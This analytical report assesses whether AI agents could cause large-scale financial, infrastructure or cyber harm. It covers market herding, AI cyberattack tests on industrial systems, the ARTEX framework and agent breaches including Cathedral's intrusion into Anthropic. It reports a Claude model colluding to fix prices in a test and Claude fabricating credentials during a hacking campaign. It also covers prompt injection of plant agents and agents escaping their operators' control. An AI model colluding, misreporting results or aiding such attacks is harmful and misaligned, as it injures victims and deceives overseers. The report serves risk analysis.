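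In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. Automated traders that scanned the news probably did much of the selling that followed, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within minutes. Doing this to AI traders would be misuse, but the attacker would only need to plant one convincing story, and the agents' own selling would then drive prices down.

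Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, also spoke on 16 November, and some reports covered the two speeches together. His concerns were mostly different, and those about AI do not require agents to trade alike. *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that he named AI and government bond markets as the risks that had grown most in a year. The AI risk was largely the boom in AI investment, which has spread from shares into debt. If investors lose faith in it, funds may have to sell their holdings at bad prices. *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (APA, 2026) reports that he also said AI's growing hacking skill posed systemic risks.

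In the Federal Reserve's November survey, 87% of contacts cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists the worries as cyberattacks, complex financing and a slowdown in AI earnings, so the figure is poor evidence that financial professionals expect agents to cause runs or crashes.

### Two failures of automated trading

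Fast automated trading seriously disrupted markets long before language models. On 6 May 2010, an investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

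At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. A five-second automatic pause on the Chicago futures exchange stopped the fall in futures, and buyers returned. Individual shares kept falling sharply because many trading firms' systems had shut off automatically, and some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back near their earlier levels within about 20 minutes, and exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

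At least one trader's manipulation also contributed to this "flash crash", though how much is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel. Regulators' first detailed report on the crash didn't mention him.

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because a single fast system malfunctioned and no automatic brake stopped it. A technician had failed to install new software on one of the firm's eight servers, and on 1 August a setting meant for the new program switched on an old one. While handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of orders to the market, and Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Its staff at first made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working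 properly.

The Knight loss was less than $500 million and came from one company's mistake, not correlated action. The flash crash was much closer to what Barr described, but share prices recovered and it did little lasting damage. Such falls don't count towards large-scale harm. To reach the threshold, a crash would have to last long enough to bankrupt firms or leave lenders and depositors unpaid.

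### Do language-model traders copy one another?

The best experiment on herding comes from the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated a laboratory study of financial professionals, using language models in place of the professionals. In the experiment, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Traders act one after another, and each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price moves to reflect earlier trades.

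A trader in the basic version should ignore the crowd. For example, if the first trader gets a good hint and buys, the price rises to 70. If the second then gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell at 70. The models made the rational choice in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But the models herded more when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit in a version where following others was the rational choice.

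This is reassuring about agents copying each other, but it doesn't test the danger that Barr described. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint, whereas real agents would read the same headline, and a thousand copies of one model can all sell in response to it even if they ignore each other.

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Henning and colleagues similarly found that language models mostly kept prices near what the asset was worth in a simulated market where people tend to create price bubbles. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. This helps avoid bubbles but is a problem if the models all make the same mistake.

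Agents that run on different models may act less alike than agents that share one. The six models in Nof1's crypto trial had very different results despite getting the same market data and instructions. The risk of a run or crash may therefore depend more on how many models are in use, and how differently firms instruct them, than on the number of agents.

The evidence on collusion is less comforting. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) simulated traders that learned by trial and error. These programs were much simpler than language models, yet they learned to hold back from competing without communicating, and made higher profits at others' expense. Language models running simulated shops have explicitly agreed to fix prices. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to make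 as much money as it could, and it persuaded its three competitors to fix the price of standard items at $2.50 and water at $3.

Collusion would probably take money slowly from other investors without causing a crash. If it worsened prices by 0.01% on $500 billion of trades a day, investors would lose $50 million a day, or $1 billion in 20 trading days. But the colluding agents would have to dominate a huge market, and a single competitor offering better prices could take their business.

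### Which protections work at machine speed

Since 2010, US regulators have added automatic brakes to share trading. Protections for banks still depend much more on people.

| Protection | How it works in the United States | Does it depend on human speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in one share | Trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | No, though people use the pause to decide what to do |
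| Market-wide halt | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the day at 20% | No, with the same qualification |
| Deposit insurance | Covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each type of account ownership | No, because the promise is already in place |
| Guarantee for larger deposits | Officials decide during a crisis | Yes |
| Central-bank lending | The bank pledges assets such as bonds and borrows cash against them | Mostly, unless the bank has pledged the assets beforehand |

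Market-wide trading halts worked as designed four times in March 2020, when the pandemic frightened investors. They would probably also stop a crash caused by a brief glitch or a false story, since someone could correct it during the pause. They would help less if the agents were all misreading true information, such as a ruling. A model that rereads the ruling after a 15-minute halt may reach the same conclusion, and the halt would then work only if people or different models stepped in to buy.

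Banking protections can be slow, as SVB's last days showed. In 2022 the bank did not test whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and during the run it could not move enough collateral into place in time. Regulators closed it on a Friday, and the government guaranteed all its deposits that Sunday. A run by agents at 2 a.m. would leave even less time, because some instant-payment networks operate around the clock while the Federal Reserve's lending desks do not. Banks can avoid some of this delay by pledging assets in advance.

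Bank deposits have no equivalent of a trading halt. A bank that stops paying out confirms its customers' fears, so halting withdrawals generally takes government action, as when President Roosevelt closed every US bank for several days in March 1933. Breeden wants authorities to consider circuit breakers or kill switches for AI agents. To apply these to deposits, banks would have to distinguish agents from customers, which they often can't do. A bank could instead delay all unusually large transfers by a few hours, but that would also hold up house purchases and payrolls.

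## Whether AI agents could disrupt power, water and other critical systems

An attacker who takes over a water utility's office network can read its email and stop it sending bills, but the water usually keeps flowing. To cut off the supply, the attacker generally also has to reach the operational technology (OT) that controls the equipment, make the equipment do something harmful, and stop the staff from fixing the problem. The best AI agents are now very good at breaking into office networks, but there is much less evidence that they could do the rest.

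### From an office network to physical harm

In most plants, the machinery takes its orders from programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. An attacker who starts in the office has to get through five stages:

1. Cross into the OT network. The attacker needs a way through the barriers around it, such as the engineers' monitoring connection.
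2. Understand the process. A controller may hold hundreds of numbered values, with no labels to show which is a tank level and which is a spare.
3. Change the process. The attacker needs the right to send commands and has to choose harmful ones, since many would only be a nuisance.
4. Get past the safety systems. Dangerous processes often have a second, independent controller that shuts everything down if, say, the pressure gets too high. Some protections are mechanical, like a relief valve, and no software can switch them off.
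5. Outlast manual recovery. Staff can unplug the controllers and work the valves or breakers by hand, and the damage usually stops growing once they succeed.

Suppose an agent that controls the office network has a 50% chance of crossing over, a 50% chance of then understanding the process, and a 60% chance of making a harmful change. It has a 10% chance of beating the safety systems and a 10% chance of outlasting the staff. Nobody has measured these figures, which serve only to illustrate the arithmetic:

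0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0015, or 0.15%

An agent that never failed at the first three stages would raise the chance to 1%, roughly a sevenfold increase. If instead the plant had no safety systems and no staff able to run it by hand, the chance would be 15%, a hundredfold increase. Better hacking helps mainly with the first three stages, so the danger it adds depends heavily on how reliably the safety systems and staff can prevent harm.

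An attacker who only wants a short disruption may not need the last two stages, and has a 15% chance of causing one in this example. Brief disruptions should therefore be much more common than disasters, which is roughly what has happened so far.

Attackers can also target safety systems. In 2017, malware called Triton targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A fault in the attack made the controllers shut the plant down safely, which exposed the intruders. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, the Triton attack took two years.

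Some attacks skip stages. An attacker doesn't have to go through an office network to reach a controller connected directly to the internet. Sometimes the operator stops the service even though the attacker never reached the equipment. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution.

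An attacker may stop a plant by accident. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so a failed attack can still interrupt a service. An AI agent could therefore cause an outage without understanding how the plant works, though it would need more luck to cause lasting damage.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

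On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The US government later blamed Russian military intelligence. The hackers had got into the companies' office networks months earlier with infected email attachments and stolen the credentials that staff used to work on the grid remotely. They then used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that passed commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

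Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Two months later, the distributors were still running their control systems in a limited way.

Even if all 225,000 customers had lost power for the full six hours, the outage would have totaled 1.35 million customer-hours. Losses would have reached $1 billion only if each customer-hour cost about $740, far more than an hour without electricity costs an ordinary household. So a skilled human team that completed the first three stages and did much to obstruct the recovery still fell well short of large-scale harm.

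According to BlueDot Impact, the hackers in Ukraine prepared for more than six months (a year and a half elsewhere in the same article) for a strike that took 30 minutes. It argues that such long preparation gives defenders a chance to find the intruders, and that AI could shorten it considerably. That is a good reason to expect more attacks to get as far as the one in Ukraine. But the hackers there had all the time they needed, and working faster would not have stopped crews from driving to the substations to restore power.

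### Tests on industrial systems

AISI's Cooling Tower range is the most direct test of whether an agent can attack an industrial system by itself. Other tests take different forms. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cybersecurity AI in OT* how their AI system performed in a contest run by Dragos, an industrial security company. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, used AI to rehearse attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. In the study that Sabin reports, the security company Frenos tested how well ten models could plan attacks.

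| Test | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Carry out a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system | Models up to February 2026: 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026: finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Dragos contest, October 2025 (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | Solve puzzles about industrial security, with some human help | 32 of 34 solved, sixth of more than 1,000 teams |
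| Simulated water plant (PNNL) | Work through an attack of more than 100 steps, with a person guiding | Three hours |
| Frenos, October 2026 (Sabin) | Draw up a plan of attack from information about the target | Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts |

Progress on Cooling Tower was quick but may have come mostly from better ordinary hacking. When Mythos Preview failed the range in April, AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking OT. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that both models got stuck on the office-network steps that come before the control system. The May success is also limited evidence about real plants, because AISI left Cooling Tower undefended and gave the attacker a foothold, as it did in The Last Ones.

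The contest result is impressive for 2025. The AI system was in first place between the seventh and eighth hours, and it might have placed higher overall if its makers had not stopped it halfway through the 48 hours. But people fetched the challenges and submitted the answers, and the system took every available hint. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes the system. Most of the challenges involved examining logs, recorded network traffic or malware, which is what defenders do after an attack. The same skill would help an attacker understand an unfamiliar plant, but the contest did not test whether the system could then damage one.

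PNNL's test shows how much AI can speed up an expert. Anthropic, whose Claude models PNNL used, says the researchers emulated attacks in far less time than a human expert would have needed. The researchers, who already had full knowledge of the simulated plant, wanted to find weaknesses before attackers do.

Frenos tested only planning, and gave the models information that a real attacker would have to collect. Its most worrying result may be the middling score of the best open-weight model from outside the United States, which succeeded in 36.2% of attempts. Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier did worse, succeeding in 17.9% to 31.9%. The result matters because developers' safeguards cannot restrain someone running an open-weight model. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the low scorers lacked the skill or refused. Its set-up was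 also fairly basic, and its co-founder, Harry Thomas, thinks a better harness could have raised the scores.

Some evidence also comes from real devices. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use.

None of these tests put an unaided agent up against a running plant with an independent safety system and a crew ready to take over by hand. At best, they measure the first three stages. A laboratory could add the other two stages to a simulated plant like PNNL's, then record how much damage an agent did before the crew regained control. Utilities would learn more from that than from another test range without defenders.

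### AI in real attacks on utilities

The best-documented attempt to use AI against a utility's control systems took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the stolen data.

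The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems. But while mapping the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected the office to the plant and correctly identified it as a possible way into the operational technology (OT) network. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the OT network.

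The attack therefore ended at the first stage, on a login page protected by a single password. If the password had been easy to guess, the attacker might have got through. The attacker would still have had four stages left, though Claude found the server quickly, which suggests that it could have helped with the second stage too.

Dragos concluded that the models contributed no new industrial techniques. They made familiar techniques much faster to carry out, and they made operational technology (OT) easier to find for someone who wasn't looking for it. Claude wrote one toolkit of 17,000 lines and kept revising the code as attempts failed. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has an interest in telling utilities that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough. That interest makes its finding of no new techniques more credible, because a more alarming finding would have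 been better for business.

Others also think AI is reducing the expertise needed to attack critical systems. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), the security specialist Markus Mueller explains that attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could target it. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think that the effort required to attack operational technology (OT) used to deter many hackers, and that AI is removing this obstacle.

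In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in American plants. The agencies said the scripts pass for ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory. They judged that the attackers were probably scouting and testing to prepare for later disruption. The targeted models include safety controllers, so the attackers may also be preparing for the fourth stage.

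Hackers disrupted American water supplies that summer, but there is no public proof that they used AI. From 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states reported attacks on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached the controllers over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, which locked the operators out. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and CISA reported that some places told residents to boil their water.

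In the August article, Sabin links the two warnings, writing that the Siemens scripts targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. The agencies did not make that link. Their July notice concerns a different manufacturer's controllers and does not mention AI. Changing the password on an unprotected controller is also easy without AI.

A British case from the same month is even less clear. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reported that the plant was down for four days. The UK's energy department called it a small-scale generator and said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. According to CPO Magazine, the government has not attributed the attack to any group. Grid operators keep spare capacity for the sudden loss of much larger power stations, so even completely shutting down one small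 generator has very little effect on the grid.

### Are small utilities and hospitals the weak point?

Several former officials expect an AI-enabled attack to hit the least protected systems. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Paul Nakasone, former head of the US National Security Agency, imagined a group losing control of its own agents, which then attack something poorly defended, such as water or food supplies. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was more worried about hospitals.

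The attacks on water systems support this view. CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Many were reachable through a cellular modem, and CISA warned that even a well-run utility may have a modem that a contractor installed and nobody recorded.

But it is hard to cause large-scale harm by attacking a small town's water system. In Braham, Minnesota, staff noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Residents never lost their water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. In nearby Plymouth, officials disconnected the hacked controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, and ran them by hand. Both accounts come from ASIS International's *OT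 Experts Call For More Controls*, which reports that at least 30 Minnesota water facilities were targeted. Across the affected states, officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

Suppose losing running water costs each resident $100 a day. A town of 5,000 people without water for three days would lose $1.5 million, so an attacker would have to cut off about 670 such towns to cause $1 billion in losses. A city of five million would lose that much in two days. The Monterrey area has more than five million people, which makes the attempt in Mexico more worrying than its outcome suggests. However, a utility of that size draws on many wells, plants and reservoirs, and an attacker would have to stop most of them.

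An attack on hundreds of small utilities at once is now plausible. *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported in December that the summer's hackers had compromised hundreds of American water treatment facilities and thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. One reason this is possible, the FBI and EPA had noted, is that contractors often give several customers the same set-up, so an attack that works on one may work on the others.

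These hackers hit almost enough targets to cause large-scale harm, but their victims recovered too quickly. AI agents could plausibly make recovery slower. A human team can't study hundreds of different plants closely enough to do lasting damage at each, but hundreds of copies of an agent might. Recovery would also be slower if many towns needed the same few contractors in the same week, as it was for airlines after the CrowdStrike outage. But each copy would still have to get past local safety systems and staff who can operate valves by hand.

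Contaminated water in one small town, however, can reach the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. In May 2000, bacteria got into a well in Walkerton, Ontario, a town of about 5,000 people, and the chlorine treatment failed to kill them. Seven people died, about 2,300 fell ill and 65 went to hospital. The failure went unnoticed for days because the operators had not been checking chlorine levels properly and had falsified their records. No hacker was involved. To repeat this, an attacker would need contaminated source water, a treatment failure and staff who noticed neither. Regular laboratory tests make that much harder, because falsifying a controller's readings does not change what is in the water samples.

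Hospitals are more exposed in one respect, because much of their office IT is critical. An attacker who stops doctors from seeing test results or prescriptions puts patients at risk without crossing into OT. Axios reported in February that the University of Mississippi's hospital system had closed all its clinics after a ransomware attack. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a 2023 paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Other patients probably died too, but many gangs attacking over about six years killed only roughly as many Medicare patients as the threshold requires from one incident or campaign.

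Attacking a supplier that many hospitals share is a more likely way to cause large-scale harm. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for a large part of the American health system. They used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. Pharmacies and hospitals went weeks without normal payments, and the attack cost the parent company, UnitedHealth, about $3.1 billion that year. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major AI-enabled attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, and Change Healthcare fits that description far better than Braham. The break-in also looks easier than GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of Zero Energy.

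### Agents that operators put inside the plant

An operator can also give an agent a role in the plant. The agent then starts past the first stage, and the operator may give it the manuals and control rights it needs for the next two. In the earlier illustration, if a mistake or a prompt injection then led the agent to take a harmful step, the chance of lasting harm would be 1% instead of 0.15%.

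Much of the known use of AI in critical systems is to assist staff. Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California use generative AI to search technical documents, and Siemens sells an assistant that helps engineers write code for controllers. A few AI systems run equipment directly. Google let one control the cooling in some of its data centres in 2018. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemicals company, adopted one from the engineering firm Yokogawa to run a distillation column, after a 35-day trial in 2022.

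Those last two are not language-model agents. They adjust a few settings within fixed limits and don't read emails or web pages, so a prompt injection can't reach them. The number of language-model agents that can send commands to utility equipment is unclear, since the Five Eyes guidance gives no figures.

An AI agent could cause harm even without permission to control equipment. For example, an agent that summarises alarms for a busy control room could leave out an important one, with the same effect as the silenced alarms in the 2003 blackout. Someone might also cause such a failure deliberately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, predicted in the Axios collection that attackers would manipulate the information that AI systems depend on, so that the systems do harm while working as designed. In a plant, an attacker might need only to add a false maintenance note.

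In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries, including Britain and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They ask operators to check first whether AI suits the job better than ordinary automation, and to find out from suppliers what AI their products already contain. Where possible, they want operators to send data out of the operational technology network for the AI to analyse, instead of giving the AI access to that network. They also say that a person should stay responsible for important decisions, and that the plant should be able to fall back on conventional controls if the AI fails. They advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

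If operators followed this advice, an agent that went wrong would still face most of the five stages. It would have no direct way to send commands and no control over the safety systems. The agencies also want staff to keep practising manual operation, because people who rely on AI for years may forget how to run the plant without it. The FBI and EPA gave water utilities similar advice after the July attacks.

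The guidance is voluntary, however, and it will be hardest to follow where agents are most tempting. A utility with three operators would benefit a great deal from an agent that monitored the plant overnight, but it has few people to test the agent or take over when it fails.

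## How attackers are using AI agents

The direction premise requires someone or something to direct an AI agent to do harm, and people clearly do this. Spies and thieves have used agents to break into banks, companies and government bodies. In November 2026, the American and British cyber agencies both reported a wave of such attacks. There is much less evidence that any of these attacks caused close to $1 billion in losses or 50 deaths.

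### How much the person does

Misuse can take a person anything from months of work to one typed sentence. It helps to separate three grades.

| Grade | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Chooses the targets and runs the attack | Helps with parts of it, such as writing code or sorting stolen files |
| Supervised | Chooses the targets and approves the main steps | Most of the work between approvals |
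| Delegated | States a goal | Everything else, possibly including the choice of victims |

Many real cases fall between grades. For example, a thief might name ten banks, start an agent and check on it in the morning. The thief has done more than state a goal but hasn't approved the main steps.

The grade matters because skilled people's time has always limited how many attacks a group can run. If an agent does a share *a* of the work, and nothing else is in short supply, the same people can run

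1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

times as many attacks. That is 5 times as many at 80%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Automating most of the last tenth of the work can therefore matter as much as automating the first nine tenths. In practice, attackers would probably run into other limits first, such as the number of victims worth attacking or their own ability to use what they steal.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

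In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into several of them, and Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*. Anthropic estimated that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. People therefore supervised the attacks, although some coverage called them fully automated.

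Anthropic reported that Claude also invented some results, sometimes claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret it had discovered. The hackers had to check its findings, which can cancel much of the gain from using an agent. If an agent leaves people 10% of the work and checking adds another 10%, they do 20% in total and can run five times as many attacks instead of ten.

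The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret. Only Anthropic had the full logs, and the share of work could be measured by the hours a human team would have needed or by the number of commands. If an agent sent thousands of routine commands while a person made five difficult decisions, the agent would account for nearly all the commands.

Anthropic banned the accounts, expanded its detection and informed the authorities and other companies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The disclosure was awkward for Anthropic because spies had used its product, though it also publicized how capable the product was.

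The hackers may not have needed AI to break in. Axios points out that China had already kept access to large parts of America's critical infrastructure for years. The campaign is better evidence that Claude saved skilled hackers a lot of labour than that it got them into systems they couldn't have breached without it.

### ARTEX and the attacks of 2026

The attacker who broke into several Mexican government organisations that winter, and tried to get into Monterrey's water controls, also had Claude do most of the technical work. In August, American agencies found AI-written scripts that searched for Siemens controllers, which look more like assisted misuse. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using evolved capabilities in AI-generated malware*, the agencies think AI greatly reduced the time and expertise needed to write them.

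By then, anyone could download ARTEX, a ready-made, open-source program that could run such attacks. It uses AI agents to test network security. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and said it was for testers who had the network owner's permission. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agents then need very little further input.

Attackers were using ARTEX by August, according to a 13 November FBI notice reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). ARTEX is a harness without its own model, so each user has to connect one. In the copies investigators examined, attackers had mostly chosen Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which were cheap and did not visibly resist when the user called the work a security test.

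Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, but other people's copies and a paid version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet by 24 November, about 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count shows how easily people could still get the tool but is a poor measure of how many attacked anyone.

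The FBI's November notice describes two campaigns in some detail. In South Korea, thieves attacked financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In the other campaign, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of companies' data. They then tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations connected to those customers. The notice does not give the number of successful sign-ins.

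Some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (more rights than an ordinary user has) in under three hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of Zero Energy took more than five. The targets differed, so these times don't show that a cheap model with ARTEX is better at hacking. According to JC Post's text of the notice, ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and websites for suppliers. Zero Energy's designers had tried to leave no easy way in, but attackers who can choose their victims can look for easier targets and so don't need the best model.

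Governments have adopted these tools too. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen prominent Chinese state-backed groups using ARTEX, and that Google found a similar tool, Cairn, in break-ins at American aerospace companies. Attackers also reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

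It is less clear how many of these attacks were fully delegated. ARTEX allows full delegation, but ThreatRoundup reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. That makes sense for spies, who want particular secrets and don't want to be noticed, but a thief who will take money from anyone has less reason to supervise.

### How many attacks there have been

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a second notice published on 5 December, describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks". (US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI.) According to the notice, the campaigns began no later than October and targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks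 targeting U.S. government* (2026) points out that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is similarly vague, reporting that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected.

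Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but again gave no number. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others left the attackers with a foothold (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both reports could be right, because the attacks the NCSC described used old weaknesses. Official information also tends to lag behind events, because victims need time to discover a break-in and decide whether to report it.

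Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published the share. There can also be more reports than attacks, because a single break-in at a shared supplier may oblige dozens of its customers to report.

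Companies that help victims recover reported a smaller increase. According to Greig, they told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than last year. But Reuters also reported that overwhelmed firms were turning victims away. Firms at capacity can't take on eight times as many cases, so their caseloads will understate a sudden rise.

### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

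In October 2026, Cathedral, a new security company founded by former members of the US government's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents found flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), which is based on a Washington Post story.

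Anthropic confirmed the break-in but described it as much less serious. It said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems after days of failed attempts to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) adds that users' conversations, source code and model weights stayed safe, and that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

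The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral had the right to do this. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

This case is hard to judge. Cathedral told the victim what it had found, which thieves and spies don't do, and there is no sign that it sold or published the records. But telling the victim afterwards is different from getting permission first. Staff could reasonably feel harmed because a stranger had seen their salaries. The makers of the flawed software also had an interest, and a customer's bug bounty doesn't necessarily give outsiders permission to attack their products.

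Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which must be carried out in a way designed to avoid harm. Whether Cathedral's work qualifies depends partly on how much data its agents opened after they had proved the flaw was real. It looks like research if they stopped at the first few records, but more like misuse, though with very little harm, if they went on reading salaries and messages to make the report more striking.

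Both companies had reasons to shape the story. A famous victim is good publicity for Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion and which has at least three federal agencies as customers. Anthropic had reasons to play the break-in down. Their accounts of the timing may both be true if Cathedral started counting its 12 hours when the agents turned to the outside software.

Whatever its legal status, the case provides evidence that Zero Energy did not, because the target was a real company with working defences. Those defences detected something, but only after the agents had reached internal records. The agents apparently could not reach Anthropic's most valuable assets, such as its model weights. They got in through a supplier's software. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, told the Post that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone.

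### Known losses and the threshold

No agency has published total losses for any of these campaigns, and neither the FBI nor CISA mentions a death or an injury. The size of each campaign still gives some idea of how far it was from large-scale harm.

| Campaign | Known size | Average loss needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 organisations attacked, several broken into | $33 million at every organisation attacked |
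| South Korean financial institutions, 2026 | About 67,000 people's information taken | $15,000 per person |
| ConnectWise customers, 2026 | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations | $444,000 per organisation |

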